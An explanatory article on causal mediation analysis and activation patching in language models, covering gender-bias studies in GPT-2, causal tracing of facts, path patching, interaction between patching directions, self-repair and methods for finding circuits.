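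$$\text{TE} = \frac{y(x_1, z(x_1))}{y(x_0, z(x_0))} - 1, \qquad \text{NDE} = \frac{y(x_1, z(x_0))}{y(x_0, z(x_0))} - 1, \qquad \text{NIE} = \frac{y(x_0, z(x_1))}{y(x_0, z(x_0))} - 1$$

The first and last rows of the table are GPT-2's real results. The two middle rows are made up, because their values depend on which neuron the researcher chooses.

| Prompt | Neuron's activation from | "he" | "she" | Ratio | Effect |
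|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | Nurse | 3.1% | 22.4% | 0.14 | baseline |
| Nurse | Man | | | 0.21 | NIE = 0.5 |
| Man | Nurse | | | 8.7 | NDE = 61.1 |
| Man | Man | 31.5% | 2.4% | 13.1 | TE = 92.6 |

(The total effect is 93.8 if the ratios are not rounded first.)

The NDE and NIE add up to 61.6, which leaves an interaction of 31. But this neuron's "man" activation multiplies the ratio by 1.5 in both prompts, so there is no interaction on the log-odds scale.

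The neuron in this procedure is at the position of the word "nurse" or "man". Each of these words is a single token, so the positions in the two prompts line up. If a researcher replaces every neuron at that position in every layer, the NIE equals the total effect, because the prompts differ only in that word.

### The 2020 study of gender bias

Vig and colleagues tested five trained sizes of GPT-2 and a copy with random weights. They used the 2,873 profession prompts described earlier to study neurons, and WinoBias (160 sentences for development and 130 for testing) and Winogender (44 sentences) to study attention heads.

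One WinoBias prompt is "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". The continuation "was caring" fits if "she" means the nurse, and "was screaming" fits if "she" means the farmer. The treatment changes "she" to "he". The outcome is the probability of the continuation that goes against the stereotype divided by the probability of the other continuation. The mediator is a head's *attention weights*, which determine how much information the pronoun's position takes from each earlier word.

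The table gives the average total effects, with the filtered sentences for WinoBias and Winogender:

| Model | Parameters | Professions | WinoBias | Winogender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, untrained | 117 million | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| GPT-2 distilled | 82 million | 130.9 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| GPT-2 small | 117 million | 112.3 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| GPT-2 medium | 345 million | 116.0 | 0.77 | 0.32 |
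| GPT-2 large | 774 million | 96.9 | 0.75 | 0.36 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.56 billion | 225.2 | 1.05 | 0.34 |

On WinoBias and Winogender, the effect mostly grew with model size and then levelled off. On the professions, it didn't grow consistently with size, although the largest model had by far the largest effect.

Vig and colleagues then looked for the components that carried the effect. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, and the strongest ones on WinoBias were in the middle layers. A search that at each step added the head that most increased the effect needed 10 heads to match the effect of changing all 144 together, and the first six came from layers 4 and 5. Many of the other 134 heads reduced the effect, so the positive and negative contributions among them may have roughly cancelled.

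Four percent of the neurons were enough to match the joint effect, and 57% of those were in the embedding layer or the first layer after it. Their location is less informative than it seems, because the activations closest to the input mainly encode which word is present, and the effect of swapping one word for another has to start there.

In GPT-2 small, the neurons' separate natural indirect effects (NIEs) added up to 4.0, while changing all the neurons together had an effect of 112.3. In GPT-2 XL, the figures were 2.9 and 225.2. Vig and colleagues conclude that neurons act synergistically, but the scale may explain much of the gap, because it measures proportional changes in a ratio. If 100 neurons each multiplied the ratio by 1.04, regardless of the others, their separate NIEs would add up to 4.0, but together they would multiply the ratio by 50.5, an effect of 49.5.

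For attention heads, by contrast, the sum of their separate effects differed from their joint effect by at most 11.3% in any GPT-2 model, and the direct and indirect effects approximately added up to the total. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* attributes this to the WinoBias prompts, which differ by only one pronoun and so change the activations only slightly. In every model except the distilled one, the heads' joint indirect effect was larger than the direct effect.

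Vig and colleagues repeated parts of the study on other models. Transformer-XL and XLNet, which also predict the next word, gave similar results for attention heads. The results were less consistent for the masked models BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa. These models fill in hidden words, so there is no single obvious way to score a continuation of several words. Across six scoring methods, the total effect in the larger BERT model ranged from 0.30 to 0.95, and the effect was concentrated in a few heads under only some of the methods. The link between size and effect also reversed on the professions, where the effect was 1.8 in the larger BERT and 3.7 in the smaller one.

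### Does "man" change only the gender?

This edit also removes the occupation, so a neuron with a large NIE may not be responding to gender. The total effect, too, reflects more than bias. Suppose a model with no stereotype about nurses gives "he" and "she" equal probabilities after "nurse" and has the same ratio of 13.1 after "man". Its total effect is still 13.1/1 − 1 = 12.1.

This number also depends on the template. Vig and colleagues confirmed that GPT-2 prefers "he" after "man" in all 17 templates, but the ratio ranged from 3.0 to 55.4. The unbiased model's total effect could therefore be anywhere from 2.0 to 54.4.

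A similar problem weakens Vig and colleagues' claim that the untrained model's tiny effects are evidence that training causes gender bias. An untrained model hasn't learned that "he" goes with "man", so its total effect would be small whether or not training adds stereotypes.

The effect tended to be larger for professions that people rated as more strongly associated with one gender, with a correlation of 0.35 to 0.45 between its logarithm and the ratings. The effect's location in the network depends on the replacement word. When Vig and colleagues replaced the profession with "person" and measured the probability of "they", the effect was spread much more evenly across the layers.

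A researcher could separate gender from occupation by comparing "The male nurse said that" with "The female nurse said that", or "man" with "woman". Neurons that carry the effect in all these comparisons are more likely to respond to gender. The WinoBias experiment comes closer to separating the two because it changes the pronoun and leaves both occupations in the sentence.

### Causal tracing and the recall of facts

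Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used patching to study how a model recalls a fact. Their method, *causal tracing*, has three runs:

- In the *clean run*, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown", and the researcher stores its activations and the probability of "Seattle".
- In the *corrupted run*, the researcher adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle", which usually makes the model lose the answer.
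- In the *restored run*, the subject is still noisy, but the researcher puts back one clean activation and records how much of the probability of "Seattle" returns.

The total effect is the clean probability minus the corrupted one, and the indirect effect is the restored probability minus the corrupted one. With the corrupted prompt as the baseline, this indirect effect is Pearl's NIE. Inserting a corrupted activation into a clean run instead measures the total indirect effect (TIE), which includes the interaction. According to *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, this reverse procedure has become the default.

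Causal tracing also uses a different treatment, adding noise to the subject's embeddings. Replacing "nurse" with "man" compares two specific meanings, while adding noise compares having information about the subject with having very little. With noise, a researcher can trace any fact without finding a suitable second subject. However, no real text produces noisy embeddings, so the model may react to them unusually.

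Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL and found an average total effect of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream at layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 points, or 47% of the total. At that token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt.

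They then measured a path-specific effect. They restored the clean state at the subject's last token but froze that token's later MLPs at their corrupted values, leaving only the paths around those MLPs. Restoring the lowest layers then had almost no effect, while restoring higher layers worked nearly as well as before. Freezing attention instead did not cause a similar loss. This is better evidence of the MLPs' role than the 6.6 points alone, because it shows that the effect of the early states depends on the MLPs above them.

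Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers store facts, and they tested this by editing one such MLP. In one test, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time. But ordinary fine-tuning of a single layer, without causal tracing, achieved 99.6%, so this success is weak evidence about where the model stores facts.

Other researchers restore an average activation instead of the one each prompt would have had, as in the experiment with scrambled word pairs in *Causality ≠ Invariance*. Every prompt then gets the same value, so the result is closer to a controlled effect than to a natural one.

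### Numbers with the same answer

Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023), in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, replaced the noise with a second arithmetic question. They ran a model on a question with the result *r*, then inserted one of its activations into a run on a question with the result *r′*. If the component carries relevant information, the model should move from *r′* towards *r*. Their indirect effect combines both changes:

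$$\text{IE} = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{P^*(r) - P(r)}{P(r)} + \frac{P(r') - P^*(r')}{P^*(r')}\right]$$

Here $P$ is the probability before the replacement and $P^*$ is the probability after it. If the probability of *r* rises from 2% to 8% and that of *r′* falls from 60% to 40%, the effect is ½(3 + 0.5) = 1.75. Most of this comes from *r*, which was unlikely before the replacement, because the formula uses relative changes. Stolfo and colleagues reached the same conclusions with differences in log probability.

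In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, the effect was large in three places: the first MLP at the positions of the numbers, attention in layers 11 to 18 at the last token, and MLPs around layer 20 at the last token. A component could have a large effect because it carries the numbers in the question or because it carries the result. To distinguish these cases, Stolfo and colleagues used pairs of questions with the same result, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. With these pairs, a component that carries the numbers should still have an effect, but one that carries only the result should not.

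The late MLPs' effect dropped sharply in this test, and the largest MLP effect at the last token shifted from layers 19–20 to layers 14–18. The attention effect still peaked at layer 13. Stolfo and colleagues concluded that attention moves the numbers to the end of the prompt, where the MLPs around layer 20 add the result.

The size of the drop may be misleading. If *r* and *r′* are the same number, the formula becomes

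$$\text{IE} = \frac{(P^* - P)^2}{2\,P\,P^*}$$

A fall in the probability from 60% to 40% then gives only 0.08. This formula tends to shrink every component's effect, whatever information the component carries, so the shift between layers is stronger evidence than the drop itself.

*What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) also compares prompts with the same answer. Suppose one prompt is "Ann red, Bob blue, Ann" and the other is "Bob blue, Ann red, Ann". The correct next word is "red" in both, so the total effect of switching prompts is close to zero. But if a head records only that Ann came first, inserting its output from the first prompt into the second makes the model answer "blue", so the indirect effect is large. The largest effects of this kind came from two heads in the first layer. Heads that retrieve the answer itself were spread over several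 later layers.

### From components to paths

Ordinary patching changes everything that a component affects, so it doesn't show which later component used the information. *Path patching* changes what one component receives from another and leaves the rest alone. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) introduced it to study how GPT-2 small picks the right name to complete a sentence. To measure the path from a *sender* head to a *receiver*, such as a later head or the final output, a researcher takes these steps:

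1. Run the model on the original prompt and an altered one, and store the activations.
2. Run the original prompt with the sender's altered activation, but freeze all other heads at their original activations. Save the receiver's new activation.
3. Run the original prompt again with only the receiver's activation replaced by the saved one, and measure the change in the output.

Freezing the other heads prevents the sender from affecting the receiver through them. The model still recomputes its MLPs in the second step, so a "direct" path from one head to another can pass through several MLPs.

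Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of paths. One of their examples is a network with two layers, $f_0$ and $f_1$, whose outputs add to a running total:

$$y = f_1\big(f_0(x_3) + x_2\big) + f_0(x_1) + x_0$$

All four copies of $x$ are normally the same input. Each copy corresponds to one path to the output, so a researcher can change a single path by changing one copy. Suppose $f_0(x) = 2x$ and $f_1(z) = z^2$, and the input changes from 1 to 0:

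| What changes to its value for input 0 | Output | Fall from 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12 | 0 |
| $f_0$ wherever the network uses it | 2 | 10 |
| Only the path through $f_0$ and then $f_1$ | 4 | 8 |
| Only the path from $f_0$ straight to the output | 10 | 2 |

Patching the component gives an effect of 10 points, and path patching shows that 8 of those points pass through $f_1$. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues explain that patching a component gives a natural indirect effect, while patching a path gives Pearl's path-specific effect. Because the network can be copied, a recanting witness does not prevent researchers from measuring the path-specific effect.

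Researchers can use the method to test an explanation as a whole. They list the paths that supposedly matter and feed a different input to all the others. If the explanation is complete, the output won't change. The *proportion explained* is 1 minus the ratio of the average change in this test to the average change when all paths receive the different input.

Their main example is *induction*. Given "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", a model predicts "athan" because "N" was followed by "athan" earlier in the text. In the standard explanation by Elhage and colleagues, an early head marks each token with the one before it. A later *induction head* finds a token whose mark matches the current token and copies it. To find the match, the head compares a *query* from the current position with *keys* from earlier positions. The content it copies is the *value*.

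Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested this in a small model with two layers of attention heads and no MLPs. They first allowed only the simplest paths for each input to the induction heads, then added paths through other first-layer heads that carry information about the same tokens:

| Input to the induction heads | Simplest paths | With added paths |
|---|---|---|
| Value | 64% | 86% |
| Query | 49% | 73% |
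| Key | 53% | 56% |
| All three | 28% | 49% |

Even with the added paths, the explanation covered only about half of what the induction heads do in this model. The standard account is therefore incomplete, which would have been hard to see from the large effects of individual heads.

A high proportion explained can also mislead. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues warn that if the other input makes a confident model fail badly, the denominator becomes so large that even a poor explanation scores near 100%.

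### Harmful requests and spoken questions

Researchers have since applied the method to behaviour with no single correct answer. Ganguli and Moraffah (2026), in *Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?*, paired harmful requests with harmless versions that differed in a few words. They inserted activations from the harmless run into the harmful one in six Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.2 models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. Instead of tracking one answer, they compared the probabilities of every possible next token:

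$$\text{IE}(M) = \lVert P_{\text{harmful}} - P_{\text{harmless}} \rVert - \lVert P^*_{\text{harmful}}(M) - P_{\text{harmless}} \rVert$$

The double bars stand for the sum of the absolute differences. If replacing component *M* reduces the distance between the two distributions from 1.2 to 1.0, the indirect effect of *M* is 0.2. The effect was positive for MLPs in the late layers, reaching about 0.15 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and close to zero for most attention blocks. Ganguli and Moraffah conclude that late MLPs are the main cause of harmful output.

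The measurement does not establish that conclusion, because a model trained to be safe will often refuse the harmful request and answer the harmless one. The component that moves the output towards the harmless run could therefore be carrying information about the refusal rather than the harm. To rule this out, a researcher would have to record whether the model complied with each request.

The results for whole layers are also puzzling. Replacing the hidden states at every position of a layer with those from the harmless run makes all later computation match that run. The indirect effect through any layer should therefore equal the full distance between the distributions. Ganguli and Moraffah describe this intervention but report effects near zero in the middle layers and below zero in the last one. Perhaps the code replaced less than the whole state, or the two prompts' tokens did not line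 up.

They also suggest that a sparse set of neurons controls harmful output, but no group of neurons stood out clearly from the rest. This result fits an effect spread over many neurons at least as well.

Modica, Landin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factual Recall Mechanisms Carry over from Text to Speech*, repeated causal tracing in SpiritLM, a model built on Llama 2 that accepts both text and speech. They used the facts from Meng and colleagues' study, along with synthesised spoken versions. With text input, the effects were concentrated at the subject and the final token, as in the original Llama 2. With speech, they were much weaker and more diffuse, though some effect remained around the subject.

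Modica and colleagues conclude that speech only partly activates the mechanisms that the model learned from text. But a spoken word can take up many speech tokens, so restoring one of them may leave most of the word noisy. The indirect effect could then be small even if the model recalls the fact the same way it does from text. Restoring all the tokens of a word together, and dividing the indirect effect by the total effect for each kind of input, would make the comparison between speech and text fairer. Modica and colleagues say they can't tell whether noise in the setup or the mapping between speech and text tokens contributed to the difference.

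### Deciding which heads matter

Patching produces an effect estimate for every component, and some estimates will be large by chance. Llama-3.1 70B has 5,120 attention heads, so testing each at the 5% level would produce about 256 false positives if none had any effect.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models*, controlled for this with a *permutation test*. If a head has no real effect, its measured effects should be positive about as often as they are negative. The test therefore works as follows:

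1. Randomly flip the signs of the measured effects.
2. Find the largest effect among all the heads.
3. Repeat this 5,000 times to see how large the largest effect tends to be by chance.
4. Keep only heads whose real effect is above the 95th percentile of these maximums.

If that percentile is 0.02, a head with an effect of 0.03 passes and one with 0.015 does not. Using the maximum keeps the chance of any false positive among all the heads to about 5%.

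Xu and colleagues gave Llama-3.1 70B 24 examples of descriptions and the words they define, then a new description such as "a small guitar having four strings". When they scrambled the examples, the heads that passed the test were mostly in layers 17 to 40. When they scrambled the new description, the heads that passed were in later layers, including the last two. This fits the idea that the model first learns the task from the examples and then applies it.

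In another of their experiments, the mediator was a *subspace*, a set of directions in the residual stream. It had about 1,180 of the stream's 8,192 dimensions. Restoring only this subspace after scrambling the new description recovered up to 98% of the lost log probability, far more than restoring a random subspace of the same size did. The random subspace is an important control because restoring that many dimensions could help regardless of what they represent.

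With enough prompts, even a tiny effect will be statistically significant. Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, therefore measured the combined effect of the significant heads. The task was to continue a pattern of three words in which the third repeats the first. Gemma 2-2B was right 99% of the time with ten examples and 1% with none. Wessel took the activations of 16 significant heads, out of 208, from the run with ten examples and inserted them into the run with none. This raised accuracy to 56%, while inserting the activations of random heads from outside the circuit left it below 1%.

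The treatment here is the ten examples, and the 16 heads' joint NIE is 55 of the total 98 points. The rest could come from components that the test missed, other paths or an interaction. Wessel also used examples of a different rule, in which the third word repeats the second. With activations from those examples, the model answered the same prompt with the second word instead of the first. The heads therefore carry information about the rule, and don't just make the model more likely to copy a word.

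*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) applies significance testing to a whole circuit, a set of components thought to perform a task. One of its null hypotheses is that the proposed circuit reproduces the model's behaviour less well than 90% of randomly chosen circuits. Rejecting this hypothesis shows that the circuit is better than most random ones, but it may still miss much of what the model does.

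## Checking component effects for interaction and other distortions

A component's measured effect depends on the rest of the network. The residual stream always carries information past the component, and later layers combine this information nonlinearly with the component's output. A head may have a large effect only because other heads are working, and an important head may show almost no effect because other heads can perform the same function.

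### Two directions of patching

Researchers usually patch activations between a *clean* prompt, on which the model shows the behaviour, and a *corrupted* prompt, on which it doesn't. If the corrupted prompt is the baseline, restoring a clean activation in the corrupted run measures the natural indirect effect (NIE), as in causal tracing, and corrupting an activation in the clean run measures the total indirect effect (TIE). *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* examines how far the two can differ.

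The difference is the interaction (INT), which takes four runs to compute: one on each prompt and one in each direction of patching.

Suppose two heads, A and B, determine whether an outcome is 3 or 0. The table shows what a researcher would find for head A:

| Rule | Both clean | Only A clean | Only B clean | Both corrupted | NIE of A | TIE of A | INT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either head is enough | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | −3 |
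| Both heads are needed | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | +3 |

A researcher who only corrupts activations will miss head A in the first row, and one who only restores them will miss it in the second.

The paper attributes the problem to the bypass, which makes each component part of a recanting witness structure, but anyone with the network can still compute all four runs exactly. The NIE and the TIE are both correct. The NIE shows whether the component can bring the behaviour back by itself, while the TIE shows how much of the behaviour the model loses without it.

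### Why small edits hide the interaction

Let $\delta_M$ be the change in the component's output between the two prompts, and $\delta_B$ the change in everything that bypasses it. Let Ψ be the outcome as a function of the residual stream just after the component. The paper shows that

$$\text{INT} = \delta_M^\top \bar{H}\, \delta_B, \qquad |\text{INT}| \le \lVert\delta_M\rVert\,\lVert\delta_B\rVert\,\max\lVert\nabla^2\Psi\rVert$$

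where $\nabla^2\Psi$ contains the second derivatives of Ψ, which measure how curved it is, and $\bar{H}$ is their average over the region between the four runs. The interaction is therefore small if the component barely changes, if the bypass barely changes, or if the later layers are nearly linear in that region.

For example, suppose the residual stream is a single number and the outcome is its square. The number is 10 on the corrupted prompt. On the clean prompt, the component adds 2 and the bypass adds 3. The outcome is 100 with neither addition, 144 with only the component's, 169 with only the bypass's and 225 with both, so the NIE is 44, the TIE is 56 and the interaction is 12. If the edit is a tenth as large, so that the additions are 0.2 and 0.3, the NIE is 4.04 and the interaction is 0.12. The interaction falls from 27% of the NIE to 3%, although the network is the same.

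Vig and colleagues found almost no interaction among attention heads when they changed "she" to "he", but a larger edit could reveal an interaction between the same heads.

To see how much the choice of direction matters, the paper ranked all attention heads by each effect and correlated the rankings. A correlation of 1 means the rankings have the same order, and 0 means they are unrelated. In one task, a sentence mentions Mary and John, then breaks off after "John gave a bottle of milk to", and the model should complete it with "Mary". In another, it should complete sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32.

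| Task | Corrupted prompt | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | One word changes between singular and plural | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
| Mary and John | The two names swap places | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | Prompts from Vig and colleagues | GPT-2 small | 0.603 |
| Years | The first year ends in 01 | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| Mary and John | Three new names, none repeated | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
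| Mary and John | Three new names, none repeated | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
| Years | The first year ends in 01 | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

The paper concludes that agreement depends on how similar the two prompts are. The number of changed words is a poor measure of this similarity, since the year task changes only two digits. Agreement depends instead on how far the activations move. A low correlation can also exaggerate the disagreement, because it gives the many heads with almost no effect as much weight as the few that matter.

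Tests on artificial networks can hide the problem too. Researchers often check their methods on small transformers that the program Tracr builds from code, so the right answer is known. In 99 of 129 such networks, the paper reports practically no interaction for any component. A method that finds the right components in these networks may still miss them in a trained language model.

### The heads that each direction misses

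*Interpretability in the Wild* identified 26 heads in GPT-2 small that handle the sentence about Mary and John. Some early heads detect that one name appears twice. *S-inhibition heads* signal which name to avoid, and *name movers* copy the other name to the end. *Backup name movers* contribute more when researchers disable the name movers, and *negative name movers* favour the wrong name.

*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* measured these heads on 1,000 prompt pairs, using corrupted prompts with three new names. The outcome is the logit difference between the right name and the wrong one. L9H9 stands for head 9 in layer 9, and the ranks are among all 144 heads:

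| Head | Role | NIE | INT | TIE | Rank by NIE | Rank by TIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name mover | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 | 1 | 12 |
| L9H6 | Name mover | 1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 | 2 | 142 |
| L10H10 | Backup name mover | 0.481 | −0.368 | 0.113 | 4 | 20 |
| L9H0 | Backup name mover | 0.076 | −0.100 | −0.024 | 12 | 128 |
| L5H5 | Detects the repeated name | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 | 19 | 2 |
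| L10H7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 | 0.365 | −1.249 | 144 | 144 |

L9H9 does more than any other head to restore the right answer, but corrupting it in a clean run reduces performance by only 0.294 (2.575 − 2.281). L9H6 is a more extreme case, ranking second by NIE but third from last by TIE, because corrupting it makes the answer slightly better. Researchers who used only the TIE would discard this head.

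The NIE misses different heads. All nine heads that help to detect the repeated name are in the top 26 by TIE, but only one of them, L5H5, is in the top 26 by NIE. This is probably largely because the corrupted prompt contains neither Mary nor John. Restoring L5H5 gives later heads the position of a name to avoid, but avoiding a position in that prompt can't favour Mary. A restored name mover already carries the name "Mary", so it can favour Mary even though the name isn't in the prompt.

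If the corrupted prompt only swaps the two names, the interaction nearly disappears. L5H5 also drops out of the top 26 by TIE, presumably because the repeated name is in the same position in both prompts, so the head outputs the same information for each. The interaction therefore depends on the prompt pair and the task as well as the head.

### Groups of components

Effects measured one head at a time don't predict the combined effect of a group of heads. Researchers *ablate* a component by replacing its activation to remove its normal contribution. Here, the replacement is the activation from the corrupted prompt. Ablating the 26 heads of the circuit lowers the logit difference by 4.75, but ablating all 144 heads lowers it by only 3.68. Ablating all the heads had the smaller effect on 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs, so a few unusual prompts don't explain the result.

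The effect of the other 118 heads depends on whether the circuit is intact. Ablating them lowers the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact, so they help, but raises it by about 1.1 once the circuit is removed, so they must then be raising the wrong name's logit relative to the correct one's. The usual test of a circuit ablates everything outside it and checks whether the behaviour survives, so it only shows what the outside heads do while the circuit is working.

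A group of 26 heads has about 67 million possible interactions among its pairs, triples and larger subsets, and a single head's interaction doesn't show which of these contribute to it. For example, L10H10 and L9H0 both have the negative interactions expected of backups, but each has almost the same effect whether or not the name movers are working. L10H2 has a smaller interaction (−0.07), yet its TIE rises from 0.05 to 0.31 when the name movers are ablated. To find out whether one component is a backup for another, a researcher has to ablate the other and measure the first one's effect again.

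### Self-repair

In all these experiments, the treatment is a change to the prompt and the component is the mediator. McGrath and colleagues made the component the treatment. They replaced the output of one layer at a time in Chinchilla 7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model, while it completed 1,209 factual prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". The outcome was the logit of the model's top answer.

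In this study, a layer's *direct effect* is its effect on the output when every later layer is held at its original value. Its *total effect* also includes the response of the later layers. For most prompts and layers, ablating the layer had a smaller total effect than direct effect. The total effect should be at least as large, because ablation may also disrupt the later layers that use the layer's output.

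Later layers partly compensated for the ablation in two ways. A later attention layer often increased its own contribution, which McGrath and colleagues call the *Hydra effect*. Late MLPs, which normally lower the logit of the top answer, also lowered it by less. When a middle layer was ablated, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. If such a layer directly adds 2 points to the logit, removing it therefore lowers the logit by only about 0.6. The direct effect of the removal is −2 and the indirect effect is +1.4, so the two partly cancel, as they could with the birth-control pill in Pearl's example.

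Compensation was most predictable at layer 23 of 32, where the size of the direct effect accounted for 92% of its variance. Almost all of the compensation there came from the MLPs. The Hydra is a misleading image for this layer because no other head took over, and the main change was a weaker opposing effect.

*Interpretability in the Wild* suggested that backup heads come from *dropout*, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. Chinchilla 7B was trained without dropout and still shows self-repair, so dropout isn't necessary for it, though it may contribute in GPT-2. McGrath and colleagues speculate that parts of a network sometimes fail during ordinary training, which would reward robustness, but they didn't test this.

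### Causes that hide each other

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, connects these results to an old problem in philosophy. Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle. In *overdetermination*, both rocks hit at once and either alone would have broken the bottle. Comparing what happened with what would have happened without one of the throws identifies neither as a cause, because the other rock would still have broken the bottle. In *preemption*, Suzy's rock arrives first, and Billy's would have broken the bottle a moment later.

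Self-repair resembles preemption. A researcher who has found the first cause can ablate it and look for what takes its place. Overdetermination gives no starting point, because ablating any one component has no effect. Mueller acknowledged in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated overdetermination in a large language model. The effects of components that favour the same answer usually add up, so each component has some visible effect.

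Partial redundancy is easier to find. In the year task, *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* reports that ablating the MLP in layer 1 lowers the outcome by 0.374 and ablating the one in layer 2 lowers it by 0.517. Ablating both lowers it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum. Each MLP has a visible effect when ablated alone, but the separate scores understate their combined effect.

Mueller advises researchers to restore activations as well as ablate them, which would reveal either of two sufficient causes. But both tests can miss causes when applied to one head at a time. Suppose an outcome is 3 if at least two of three heads are clean, and 0 otherwise. Corrupting one head in a clean run leaves two clean, so the outcome stays at 3. Restoring one head in a corrupted run leaves only one clean, so the outcome stays at 0. The NIE, the TIE and the interaction are all zero for every head, although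 the three heads fully determine the outcome. To detect their effects, researchers would have to change two heads at once.

Also, if one thing causes a second and the second causes a third, the first doesn't always cause the third. In another of Mueller's examples, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, the hiker ducks, and the hiker survives. The boulder caused the ducking and the ducking saved the hiker, but the boulder didn't cause the survival. Similarly, one neuron can affect a second neuron that affects the output, without the first having any overall effect on the output.

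A search that keeps only components with an effect on the output leaves out such steps. Mueller gives the example of Pythia 70M, a small language model in which a previous study had found a feature that continues numbered lists. The study's graph showed nothing leading into this feature. When Mueller used the feature's activation as the outcome, the search found earlier features that detect single numbers, then sequences of numbers, then increasing sequences.

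### Searching for groups

GPT-2 small's 144 heads can form about 2 × 10⁴³ groups, so nobody can test them all. Two methods from 2026 use gradients to search for good groups instead.

In *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wei and colleagues (2026) give each component a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of its activation comes from the other prompt. Gradient descent adjusts all the numbers at once to increase the effect, while a growing penalty moves them towards 0 or 1. The search stops when the group of components is small enough.

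They compared the new method with choosing the heads with the largest individual effects, and with the greedy search that Vig and colleagues used, which adds the best remaining head at each step. With 10% of the heads in GPT-2 medium, the effect on the Winogender sentences was 0.191 for the individually strongest heads, 0.203 for the new method and 0.208 for the greedy search. The greedy search took almost six hours and the new method about a minute and a half.

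Yan and colleagues state that their method outperforms choosing the individually strongest heads for every model and group size. Their results contain an exception: with 10% of heads in Llama-3.2-1B on Winogender, the strongest heads scored 0.450 and the new method 0.366. They also show that for many pairs of components, the joint effect differs from the sum of the separate effects. But their gender-bias measure, like that of Vig and colleagues, is a proportional change in a ratio, so even independent effects would not sum to the joint effect.

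Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, also deal with self-repair. While they corrupt a group of heads, they can hold some later components, called *witnesses*, at their original values so that they can't compensate. In the rock example, this amounts to supposing that Billy's rock misses, which makes Suzy's throw matter again. Without witnesses, GPT-2 small's backup name movers have a larger TIE than the name movers (0.74 against 0.14). With witnesses, the name movers have the larger TIE (1.16 against 0.60).

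Their search method, JuntaLearner, starts with large groups of heads and gradually shrinks them. It was tested on five tasks in each of three models. One score measures how much of the behaviour a circuit preserves when the researchers ablate everything else. Another measures how much of the behaviour disappears when they ablate the circuit, and a third subtracts the damage that this does to other tasks. All three have a maximum of 1 and give extra weight to small circuits:

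| Method | Behaviour preserved | Behaviour removed | Removed, minus damage to other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, settings chosen for each task | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.48 |
| Ranking single heads by TIE | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.47 |

The first row is too favourable because Vaidyanathan and colleagues chose the settings using the scores they report. The second row has the same problem to a lesser degree, and its lead over single heads is tiny. Better evidence comes from a public benchmark, where a single run of JuntaLearner without further tuning beat the average for single-component TIEs on all three scores. JuntaLearner was also faster on the largest model, taking about 15 minutes on the slowest task, compared with 97 minutes for testing every head.

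Witnesses were less useful for the search than the GPT-2 example suggests. Holding all eligible witnesses fixed lowered all three scores on GPT-2 and Llama, and on Qwen3 it improved only the score that accounts for other tasks. Starting with large groups helped on every model. Testing heads together may already reveal most of what the witnesses were meant to show.

### Directions that activate a dormant path

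Researchers often patch a single direction in a component's activations instead of the whole component, because a concept may correspond to a combination of neurons. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show that such a patch can work even if the model doesn't normally use that direction. Their toy network turns an input *x* into three hidden numbers and adds them up with weights of 0, 2 and 1:

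$$(h_1, h_2, h_3) = (x, 0, x), \qquad y = 0\,h_1 + 2\,h_2 + 1\,h_3 = x$$

The first number varies with the input but is disconnected from the output. The second is dormant, meaning it is always zero but changing it would change the output. Only the third carries the signal from the input to the output.

Suppose a researcher runs the network on an input of 1 and patches in the activation from an input of 5, but only along the direction halfway between $h_1$ and $h_2$. The difference of 4 in $h_1$ becomes a change of 2 in both $h_1$ and $h_2$, so the hidden values go from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as if the input had been 5, although $h_3$ never changed.

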